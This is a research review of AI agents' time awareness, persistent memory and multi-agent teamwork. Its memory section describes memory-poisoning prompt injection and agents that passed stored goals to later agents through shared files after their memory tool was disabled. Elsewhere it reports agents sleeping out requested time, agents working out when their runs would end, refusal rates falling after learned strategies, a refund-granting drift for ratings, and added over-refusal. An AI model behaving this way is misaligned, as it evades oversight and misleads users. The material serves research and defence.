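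The researchers made three versions of every conversation, which differed only in the time gap before the last question. For stock prices the typical gaps were 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours. For baggage rules they were 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months. At least five people judged whether the agent in each version should call the tool again or answer from what it had. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the judgments were clear and tested 18 models on them.

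The score is the average of how often the model called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they did not. A model scores 50% if it always calls the tool, never calls it, or guesses. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, some of the larger models improved, but none scored above 65%.

When Cheng and colleagues stated the elapsed time outright, most models did no better, and the few that improved gained at most four percentage points, so difficulty with subtracting dates does not explain these results. Timestamps made most models call the tool more often, whether or not people thought it necessary. Models also called the tool more often in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar, which suggests that they used the number of messages as a rough measure of how much time had passed. Qwen3 models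 mentioned timestamps in their written reasoning less than 4% of the time.

A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training small open models on the human judgments produced large gains, including in settings left out of the training. The low scores therefore reflect a lack of training more than an inability to learn. They also come from older models and were graded against what people preferred, not whether the information had changed, so they don't give an error rate for the agents of late 2026.

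### Working for a requested time

Some recent agents control their running time well if they have a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, software projects and office work, and added an instruction to work for a stated time. The requested times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours, although only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours. Each agent did each task three times, starting fresh each time, and the requested time usually quadrupled from one run to the next.

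These agents could check the time. Both harnesses let them run a command that shows it, and the researchers supplied a clock tool for the question sets that otherwise allowed no tools. The experiment therefore tested whether agents use a clock well. A timer outside the sandbox recorded the result.

The three agents were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex. In the table, a run counts as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time. The typical deviation is the factor by which runs missed that time, so a ten-minute request that takes either 5 or 20 minutes counts as 2×. The last column compares runs of the same task.

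| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Change in running time when the request is 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 1.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 12.1× |

Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about a third of the requested time. The requested time affected it more when the work was open-ended. On one optimization problem, for example, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. Astra still followed requests far more closely, so most of the difference comes from the models.

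A clock only helps an agent that checks it. A model can't check the time while it is generating text, so it has to stop and call a tool. When asked to take 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable in Codex reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. It then started counting from that reading and answered 15 minutes into the run.

An agent that ends on time may not have worked for the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify. In 14, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was nearly up. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. Sleeping was more common in the on-time runs on tasks with tools, occurring in 14 of 49.

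More time often didn't improve the results. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, each agent scored the same when asked to work for the longest time as for the shortest, and it improved on only about a quarter. If a user asks for an hour of work on a question that takes a minute, the agent should report that it finished early instead of waiting silently.

Astra was good at working for a requested length of time, but not at predicting how long a task would take. When no duration was requested, all three agents usually overestimated, before starting, how long they would take. Their typical errors were 2.6× for Fable, 2.9× for Astra and 3.8× for Sol. When Astra had a time to aim for, its typical error was 1.18×.

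### Estimating time after the clues are gone

Agents were much better at estimating how long a finished task had taken, as long as the record of the run still contained clues about time, such as running times in test reports, dates in file listings and timestamps in build logs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks, removed these clues in stages, and asked each agent how long its run had lasted.

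Turning off the tools changed the estimates little, because the transcript still contained clues. The study came closest to testing an agent without a clock when the researchers removed the timestamps and other cues. Sol's typical error then rose from 1.07× to 5.38×. Fable's rose 1.9-fold and Astra's 2.5-fold, both to about 2.6×.

The size of the increase should be treated with caution because the last stage also removed the models' hidden reasoning, which may have shown how long the work had taken. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from science questions, where reasoning makes up most of the run. Without those questions, the typical errors after stripping were 2.0× for Fable, 1.7× for Sol and 1.4× for Astra. The paper is also inconsistent about the runs. According to its introduction, the questions were padded to a requested time, but according to its methods, the runs had no requested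 duration.

### When the date is wrong

If the prompt contains no date, a model has to guess it from its training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) has models name the year from a month and a day of the week, such as a Sunday in May. Every year has Sundays in May, so these details don't help identify the year. Training data ends some time before a model's release, and people may use the model for years afterwards, so a guess based on that data will tend to be too early.

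An agent with the wrong date can reason correctly from it and still do harm. Suppose the agent repairing the billing program believed it was last year. It would conclude that a customer whose trial ended last month had months left, and might change a function that was working. It might also search for outdated release notes, or treat a recent log entry as corrupt because its date seemed to be in the future. Running the tests might not reveal the mistake, because the agent could write new tests using the same wrong date.

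A wrong date can cause failures even when no model believes it, as a case documented in AgentTime shows. The researchers' own software stamped every file submitted for one set of programming tasks with 1 January 1970, the date from which many computers count time. A Python packaging tool that many of the agents had used rejects files dated before 1980, so 14 of 47 submissions failed to build and scored zero. The researchers changed the date to 1 January 2000 and graded the work again. Without that correction, a fault in the clock data would have been counted as a failure by the agents.

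### Supplying elapsed time outside the prompt

Hostile or mistaken text can contradict timestamps in a prompt, a long context can bury them, and they can reveal a system's timing to anyone who sees the prompt. For these reasons Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, tried passing elapsed time directly into a model's internal calculations.

Trusted software supplies τ, the number of seconds since some event, such as the moment a program saved a result. The system converts τ into 31 numbers, which are sines and cosines at 15 time scales together with log(1 + τ). Small trained layers turn these into a scale *γ* and a shift *β*, and apply them to the values *h* inside the model:

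*h′* = *h* + *α*(*γh* + *β*)

The strength *α* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before, and the time gradually begins to affect it during training. The model is Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Its original weights stay fixed, and the added parts make up about 0.3% of the total.

The researchers tested the system on questions with four possible actions. For example, if a saved result is valid for an hour, the right action is to reuse it when τ is less than an hour and to refresh it otherwise. The model chose correctly 93% of the time with the true τ, 55% with τ set to zero, and 33% with a τ taken from another question. When given another question's τ, it usually chose the action that would have been right for that τ. The model used the time it received without checking it, so a faulty clock would have led it to make confident mistakes.

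Keeping time out of the prompt did not make the model more accurate. A version trained with timestamps in the prompt got 99% right, and a short program that applied the rules got everything right. Siavoshian and colleagues accept that ordinary code is better for simple expiry checks. The hidden number's advantage is that text in the prompt cannot overwrite it. When the prompt gave a false time, the model still acted on the hidden one in 91% of cases. However, it got only 51% right on questions purely about when a usage quota resets, a rule that training had covered only in combination with others.

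### Why engineers restrict clocks

Engineers sometimes withhold the time so that an agent cannot plan around it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents that used an outside service to work out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. Removing the clock tool is not enough, since dates and running times also appear in ordinary output. Stripping those out as well removes information the agent may need, such as the order of events in a log or a slowdown in a test. An agent without any time information also can't keep to a deadline.

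Freezing the clock makes runs repeatable, as the laboratory's version of the billing repair requires. But if every reading is identical, no time seems to pass. Saved results never expire, measured running times are all zero, and a program that waits for five minutes to pass will wait forever. Most computers keep a counter of elapsed seconds separate from the calendar date, so an engineer can often freeze the date and leave the counter running, which keeps timeouts that use the counter working.

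A simulated clock can run at whatever speed an experiment needs. Cheng and colleagues could test a three-month gap just by writing different timestamps. Wang and colleagues built a game in which an agent searches a grid for a bomb before it explodes, and made the countdown depend on how much the agent wrote. For example, 500 tokens of reasoning might take 5 seconds off the clock. A model on a slow server was therefore at no disadvantage. Two of the four models tested clearly wrote less as time ran out.

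Simulated time can teach or measure the wrong habits. If only the tokens an agent uses count against it, the agent has no reason to avoid a download that would take an hour in reality. A false date also has to agree with everything else the agent can reach. Secure websites use certificates valid only between certain dates, so a sandbox set to the wrong year may be unable to connect to them. Contradictory dates can also reveal that a scenario is a test.

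The time an operation takes can depend on secret data, so a program can learn something about that data by timing the operation. A coarser clock, such as one that shows only whole minutes, makes small timing differences harder to measure. This slows the leak but doesn't stop it, because the program can recover some of the lost detail by repeating the measurement many times.

A coarse clock is a bigger problem for short jobs than for long ones. If the clock ticks once a minute, an interval between two readings can be wrong by almost a minute. AgentTime's 5% margin is under 4 seconds for a 75-second request, so an agent with such a clock could meet it only by luck. For an eight-hour request the margin is 24 minutes, so an error of less than a minute hardly matters.

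## What happens when an agent keeps no memory between sessions?

An agent with an accurate clock can still start a session without knowing what it did in the last one. Losing persistent memory barely lowers an agent's score on some tasks and removes most of it on others, depending largely on whether the same information also exists elsewhere.

### Weights, context, summaries and notes

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, hold its general knowledge, such as how to write a date comparison. Running sessions doesn't change them. A summary made during a long session keeps the main points but can drop details such as the exact wording of an error. The context window and its summaries normally disappear when the session ends. Persistent memory remains, and may be a text file of notes, a database of old conversations, or a list of facts that another program extracted from them.

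Zhou and colleagues compare persistent memory to a shopping list, which turns a recall problem into an easier recognition problem. A note helps only if it gets back into the context window. Some harnesses load every note at the start of a session, and others load notes only when the agent searches for them. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) keeps its notes in ordinary text files. After a reset, its prompt contains its file of general knowledge in full but only a one-line summary of each past event.

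Suppose the developer of the billing program wipes the agent's notes after the repair, and a month later asks it to lengthen the free trial. The agent can still read the corrected function, run the tests and look through the history of changes to the code. But the developer explained in a chat why the trial includes its final day, so the agent can't find the reason in the code unless someone also put it in a comment. The agent also has no record of its failed attempts, so if upgrading the date library broke the invoices last time, it may try the same upgrade again.

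Wiping the notes therefore leaves a good deal behind, and some agents use this. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes evaluations in which agents stored goals for a later agent to pursue. When the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents passed the goals through shared files. A complete reset has to discard the file system too. For the billing program, that would mean keeping only the changes that someone has reviewed.

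### How much agents lose without memory

An early experiment, *Generative Agents* (2023), had people judge how believably simulated characters answered questions about their lives. The full system scored 29.89. It scored 25.64 without planning and reflection (drawing general conclusions from events), and 21.21 without memory as well. Removing memory accounted for about half of the total drop. But believability is a weak guide to whether an agent can do useful work.

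Later tests measured correct answers. In *AI YOU Town* (2026), removing memory cut GPT-5.4's average score from 0.628 to 0.417 on 300 questions about long conversations. *AstroMemBench* (2026) tested agents for spacecraft on 2,240 tasks that depended on earlier interactions. An agent with no added memory system scored 62.0 percentage points lower when it started a new session than when it continued the old one. The drop was 11.9 points with Mem0, a program that stores extracted facts, and 29.2 points with a search over past records. Within a single session, Mem0 and the search scored about the same, so a test that never restarted the agent would not have shown the difference.

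Coding agents lose much less without memory. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, running an open DeepSeek model, work through old tasks from a software project in date order. They then froze its memory and gave it a later task from the same project. On 133 tasks that the agent had mostly failed in earlier trials, it succeeded in 35.3% of runs without memory and at best 42.6% with it. On a sample of the 211 tasks it had mostly solved, it succeeded in 94.0% of runs without memory, and its averages with the five memory systems tested ranged from 93.3% to 94.9%.

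When these results are weighted by the number of tasks in each group, the average memory system adds an estimated 2.3 percentage points across the whole set if the history contains only related tasks, and about 1 point if it also contains unrelated ones. A likely reason for the small gain is that a code repository already holds most of what a repair needs, whereas an old conversation may be the only place where a user stated a preference.

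Some tests can't show any benefit from memory. Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, switched memory on and off for sets of unrelated questions, each supplied with its own evidence. Accuracy changed by an average of 1.5 points, which was within the margin of error. For about three quarters of the questions, the memory store contained nothing similar enough to retrieve. Their earlier tests had shown false gains, including one of 37 points that came from reading the answers differently in the two conditions and another that came from repeated runs retrieving their own previous answers.

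Tests of recall can also overstate how well agents use what they remember. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones, such as buying a stand that fits a television bought in an earlier session. Agents that scored near the maximum on recall tests completed few of these tasks.

Long simulations of running a business give mixed evidence on whether memory helps agents. In *YC-Bench* (2026), only 3 of 12 models running a simulated company increased its starting capital, and use of a scratchpad for notes was the strongest single predictor of success. Better models may take more notes, so this doesn't prove that the notes helped. *Vending-Bench* (2025) varied how much recent history GPT-4o mini could see, from 10,000 to 60,000 tokens, while it ran a vending business. The agents that could see more did worse, but that model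 is now old.

### When plain text works as well

The simplest memory system, which engineers call retrieval, saves the raw text of past sessions, searches it for passages related to the current question, and adds them to the prompt. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 11 systems that rewrite the history into facts, summaries or linked records. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-5.6 Luna. LongMemEval mostly tests direct recall, and the other two tests ask more complex questions.

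| What the model received | LongMemEval | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 17.6 | 28.5 | 8.5 |
| Full history | 84.0 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Plain retrieval, two searches | 90.0 | 48.4 | 34.5 |
| The 11 memory systems | 63.0–84.0 | 38.2–45.9 | 22.9–38.4 |

Plain text, either searched or supplied in full, beat every dedicated system on all three tests, although a few dedicated systems scored slightly higher on some tests with two smaller models. He and colleagues traced part of the loss to the rewriting, which dropped or distorted facts. Some systems had kept the facts but split or reworded them, so searches no longer found them. *RecMem* (2026) also shows the value of the original wording. Removing its raw records cut its score from 81.1 to 51.9, while removing its summaries of events cut it only to 79.9.

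A long context window can replace a memory system if the history fits. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored 0.656 on LongMemEval, and the same model with the full history scored 0.666. The contents of the history also matter. In *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), which uses questions about building projects, agents given every past user message reached 95.1% memory accuracy, but adding the assistant's own replies lowered it.

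When Chen and colleagues put the full, raw records of earlier tasks into the prompt, the agent needed about 34% fewer steps, probably because it could see which files it had inspected and what had failed. But on the harder tasks, it read 2.5 to 5 times as much text and solved slightly fewer tasks than with the best memory system.

### Old mistakes and gradual drift

Memory can make an agent fail at tasks it can solve without it. Chen and colleagues took 76 tasks that the agent had solved in every run without memory and examined the runs in which it failed with memory. Memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision in 115 of these failed runs, or about 3% of the 3,420 runs implied by the study's design. The most common error was applying an old solution to the wrong part of the program, sometimes after finding the right file.

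An error can also return after someone deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent might infer a faulty rule from its records, act on it, and then infer the same rule again from the records of those actions. They tested several designs on simulated housework, shopping and science tasks with three open models. Agents that kept only their inferred rules succeeded on 49.0% of new tasks, and agents that kept only raw records succeeded on 53.5%. The best design, which succeeded on 59.9%, kept the raw records, wrote fresh guidance when a task called for it, and discarded the guidance afterwards.

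In a direct comparison across four settings, discarding the guidance beat storing it by 3.3 to 28.0 points. The evidence for the loop is weaker, because the researchers found only associations between earlier and later faulty rules. Their results also don't favour having no memory, since a basic agent without memory succeeded about 41% of the time, averaged over the same nine combinations of model and task.

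Memory can change an agent's conduct as well as its skill. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests before the repairs and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Some of the effect may come from having any long text about coding in the prompt, because the comparison agent had no strategies in its prompt.

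The change can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job lasting 100 rounds, the agent's behaviour stayed stable until about round 60. Shortly before then, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. Telling agents to treat memories as references instead of rules helped only partly, raising the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the initial rate.

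### Planted notes

An attacker can use memory to make one successful prompt injection last. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that outside content could cause ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false information about a user. This information could affect the assistants' answers and actions after the original content was gone. Defensive instructions in the prompt worked inconsistently. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents without defences answered 91% to 97% of questions correctly with clean memory. Planted memories moved 55% to 67% of their answers towards the attacker's target. Memories that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those from the user.

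How the harness loads notes probably matters too. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested two assistants and found Hermes more vulnerable than OpenClaw to every type of attack tried. Hermes puts its stored memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw's agent has to search its memory. Hermes also saves information more freely, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of automatic loading.

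*MemoryDojo* (2026) writes *M*ₜ for the contents of memory after session *t*. Hostile text that an agent reads in session *t* can enter *M*ₜ and from there reach every later session. Suppose the billing agent reads the planted line in the release notes and saves "free trials never expire" to its own notes as company policy. The developer runs one session a day for the next 30 days, and the harness loads the agent's notes each time, so the false policy reaches all 30 sessions even though the attacker acted only once. If the developer had wiped the agent's notes after the first session, the attack would have affected only that session.

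At *MemPoison*'s rates, the false note would change the outcome in about 16 to 20 of the 30 sessions, assuming each raised a relevant question. A reset doesn't undo a bad edit that the first session already made, and it doesn't help if the agent rereads the same release notes every day.

### Familiar users and other people's secrets

An agent that remembers a user may agree with that user too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems and found that the models were more sycophantic than when they read the plain chat history. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts for storage, which may keep a user's opinion but lose the discussion that cast doubt on it.

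Personal information seems to matter more than the extra text. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that adding personal information to the prompt made models more open to the user's opinions in debates, while adding neutral text had no measurable effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models generally agreed with users more when given stored user profiles, but Llama 4 Scout did not.

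A shared memory can also reveal one user's information to another. The survey of memory security describes MemLeak, an experiment with invented users in which a search of a shared store returned other users' entries. Separate stores prevented this, as did checking who owned each entry before the agent could use it.

Leaks are harder to prevent when the agent stores lessons drawn from private work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that learns one scientist's preferred crystallography methods and saves them in a shared guide. A colleague who asks about the group's activities might then learn of unpublished research. Because people also disagree about what is private, *Who Remembers What?* (2026) gives simulated users different privacy preferences, plants personal facts in files the agent may open, and checks whether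 those facts reach another user's memory store.

### Ways to limit what carries over

The table below shows the results of applying the main measures to the billing example. In each row, the agent runs one session a day, and a false note is saved just before the 30 sessions begin.

| Measure | Later sessions that read the false note | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every note | 30 | Errors stay until someone notices |
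| Full reset after each session | 0 | Useful lessons are lost too |
| Notes expire after seven days | 7 | The agent has to relearn anything older |
| Separate store for each project, with 10 of the sessions on billing | 10 | Lessons don't carry over between projects |
| Read-only memory, with a person approving additions | 0 if the reviewer rejects the note, otherwise 30 | Reviewing takes time |
| Rollback after discovery in the tenth session | 10 | Good notes from the same days are lost |

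Expiry fails if the agent copies an old note into a new one, because the copy gets a new date. The harness can prevent this by keeping the original date on each copy. Some notes should also expire later than others. The rule about the trial's final day holds until the company changes it, but a note that a server is down may be wrong within an hour.

Separate stores for each user and task prevent leaks and stop a bad note from spreading, but the agent has to learn the same lessons again for each store. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise in which users share reusable experience and keep their preferences separate. The crystallography example shows the weakness of this plan, since a reusable method can itself be confidential.

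Read-only memory suits knowledge that rarely changes, such as how to run the tests. The agent can use these notes, but hostile text it reads can't make it change them. The harness or file permissions have to enforce the restriction.

Recording each note's source lets the harness trust a line from a web page less than a decision by the developer, though this doesn't block anything by itself. It also makes rollback more precise. Wang and colleagues label each record with the stored rules that were in the agent's prompt at the time. With similar labels, an engineer who finds a false note could trace the later notes and code changes that may depend on it, and check those instead of deleting everything added since.

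### When routine resets are worth the cost

Routine resets make the most sense when sessions are independent or the agent reads a lot of untrusted text. They also lose little information when reviewed files already hold the important knowledge, as in many software projects. A personal assistant loses much more, because its user may have stated a preference only once, in conversation. The user also has to repeat old corrections.

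As a rough example, suppose that relearning takes five minutes a session, and that a false note wastes an hour in each session in which the agent reads it. Over 30 sessions, resetting takes 150 minutes. Keeping notes loses no time if they are all sound, but 1,800 minutes if a false one gets in at the start. Resetting therefore takes less time on average if the chance of a false note is above 150/1,800, or 8.3%. If the developer would find and remove the note after ten sessions, the loss falls to 600 minutes and the threshold rises to 25%. But if a false note could lead to an irreversible payment, even a small chance of one may justify resetting.

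The developer can avoid part of this trade-off by moving important knowledge out of the agent's private notes. If the rule about the final day is in a code comment and a test checks it, the agent can find it after a reset, and anyone who reviews the code can correct it.

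## What happens when an agent is cut off from people and other agents?

Even with its notes intact, the agent that repaired the billing program needed the developer's decision about the trial's final day. It is harder to judge whether it also needed the second agent's review, because a reviewer that has already talked with the first agent may repeat that agent's mistakes.

### Agents with no task

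In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, with a prompt telling the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the text the agent wrote at the end of one cycle became its input for the next. The agent could also store notes and send messages to a human operator.

Szeider found three patterns of behaviour. In seven runs the agent set itself a project and carried it out, in four it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

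| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one o3 run, the agent read about ant colonies, designed a search algorithm that marks bad routes as well as good ones, and wrote a simulation of it. It couldn't run the code, but it found four bugs by working through the code step by step. A Gemini agent wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. No agent asked for more capabilities or complained about its limits.

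These agents were far from isolated. They kept their memory between cycles, and Claude Sonnet 4 sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run. The operator's replies could change what an agent focused on. When an Opus agent described its exchange with the operator as a game, the operator answered that the game could not be infinite because people die, and the agent spent the rest of its run on the meaning of finite things.

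The instruction "Do what you want" is also an input, and the same prompt described the agent as designed for continuous exploration and told it to choose what to explore, which favours inquiry over stopping. The models also ran with little randomness in their word choice, so three similar runs of one model are weaker evidence of a fixed tendency than they appear. The experiment shows how 2025 models responded to one open-ended prompt, and another prompt might have produced different patterns.

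Szeider thinks training on human writing most plausibly explains the philosophical texts. He also had each model rate, from 1 to 10, how much experience the agents in the records had. The same record could score anywhere from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it, so the ratings aren't evidence of experience.

### Two copies of a model in conversation

Some developers have replaced the operator with a second copy of the model. Anthropic found in 2025 that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words (recounted in Ko and Geiping, 2026, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*). Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points.

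Some other companies' models do this too. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had copies of seven models exchange 60 messages, starting with "Hello!" and a prompt that left the subject open. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the meditative state within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach it.

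When one of these finished conversations was placed in the prompt before harmful requests, every model that had room to improve gave safe responses more often, though GPT-4.1 nano improved only slightly. Grok also refused about six times as many harmless requests as it did without the conversation. The meditative content may not explain the safer responses, since a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer.

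Ko and Geiping cite one proposed explanation for the drift, that each copy replies in a slightly stronger version of the other's tone, so small tendencies build up over many turns. A person who brought in a new fact or request would probably interrupt this.

Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Two copies of the same model tended to end in a style typical of that model, even when neither had a side to defend. One of their measures is weaker evidence for this than they suggest. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's messages, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the distance includes both models' spreads, so the value can never fall below 1. Two models whose messages varied equally and overlapped completely would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The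 plotted conversations and repeated runs are better evidence.

### One agent or several

An engineer can give a task to one agent or divide it among several. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared these options in 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using the same tools and prompts. In some teams, the agents worked separately and software joined their outputs. In others, a coordinator assigned the work and combined the results. In a third design, the agents exchanged messages freely, and a hybrid design had both a coordinator and direct exchange.

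The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed. Values marked "about" follow from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Coordinator | Free exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Web research | 31.8 | about 21 | about 32 | 34.7 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
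| Planning in a game | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

On command-line work, agents working separately did about as well as a single agent (35.0% against 34.4%), while teams with a coordinator scored 27.8%. Across all six kinds of task, agents that communicated freely averaged 47.7% and a single agent averaged 46.6%, but the communicating agents took 26 turns per task, compared with 7 for the single agent.

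Much of the difference comes from how easily each task can be divided among agents. In the financial work, one agent could read the news while others studied company filings and operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In the planning game, each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the item. A team assigned the recipe lookup and the stock check to separate agents, although neither job needed its own agent, and used much of its budget on messages.

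In the study, separate agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the rate for single agents (53.4%), while teams with a coordinator failed on 53.7%. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and that a coordinator held this to 4.4 times. It describes amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, but in the full paper these numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused.

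The separate agents also could not correct one another, because the software joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence about independent agents that do vote.

It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues say the systems were matched for reasoning tokens, yet they report that a single agent had about three times as much success per token as teams that had a coordinator or communicated freely. The success rates were nearly the same, so both statements can be true only if the researchers counted different tokens for each.

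### Does a strong agent need a team?

Kim and colleagues propose as a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent completes about 45% of the tasks. A strong agent leaves less to improve, while the overhead of coordination remains. For 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent.

The threshold is uncertain because it is the ratio of two estimates from a statistical model, and one of them, the direct effect of adding agents, could plausibly be zero. The table also contains an exception, since free exchange helped with office tasks even though a single agent already completed 62.9% of them.

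Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, with a model playing the customer. They compared a single agent with a team of three: a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and one that advised on company policy. All four agents ran on the same model, and the team's agents shared a limit on how much they could write. In about 7,950 conversations, the team never did better than the single agent with the study's standard simulated customer. In the main analysis, the team scored 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

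However, the team's coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent exactly followed only about a quarter of the coordinator's orders to change data. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not repeat the full experiment with it. Using a different model as the customer also turned one tie into a 10-point advantage for the team. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this particular team than against teamwork in customer service.

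*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) supports the same conclusion without that handicap. On questions that require combining several facts, a single agent matched or beat five team designs with the same thinking budget. This did not hold when the researchers made it harder for the single agent to use the text in its context. A team may therefore help when one agent has more material than it can handle well.

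Very weak models don't gain much from teamwork. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found no benefit from elaborate designs when the underlying model was too weak, and larger designs were no more consistent from run to run. Token use also limits team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams of agents building applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but total token use kept rising as teams grew.

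### Why separate judges can do better

Suppose five agents each judge whether a change to the billing program is correct, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 83.7%

If all five agents always give the same answer, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent. If they share one judgment half the time and judge independently the other half, the majority is right 76.8% of the time.

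Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of judges. For *N* judges whose errors have correlation *ρ*:

*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.5, five judges carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and thirty carry as much as 1.9. Adding more judges never brings the equivalent to 2.

Independence helps a majority vote only when the judges are usually right. If each judge is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of five independent judges is right 31.7% of the time. When a question has many possible wrong answers, the wrong votes are split among them, so the right answer can win even when most judges are wrong.

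### How often models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model are far from independent. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave the same questions to up to 30 copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. On hard multiple-choice questions, the copies' answers had a correlation of about 0.97 before they communicated. This figure includes agreement on right answers, so it doesn't measure how often the copies made the same mistake. After a debate, the answers of 30 copies were about as varied as those of 1.2 independent agents.

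On mathematics problems with open answers, the copies' initial answers differed more, and debate made them more alike. After debate, the answers of 30 copies were about as varied as those of 1.8 independent agents. When each copy reconsidered only its own answer, the equivalent was about 6 independent agents. But most of this extra variety was in wrong answers, and it improved accuracy little. The team's accuracy started at about 10% and rose by 18.2 percentage points when the copies reconsidered alone, compared with 16.4 when they debated.

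The gain therefore came mainly from agents reconsidering their answers. The variety of their answers was almost the same when they saw answers to unrelated problems as when they reconsidered alone. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens per effective agent.

Mixing models from different families reduced the overlap. A team of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models could be as varied as about 1.9 independent agents on the multiple-choice questions, up from 1.2, and 2.9 on the mathematics, up from 1.8. Most of these models were small, but copies of a newer Gemini model agreed with each other even more.

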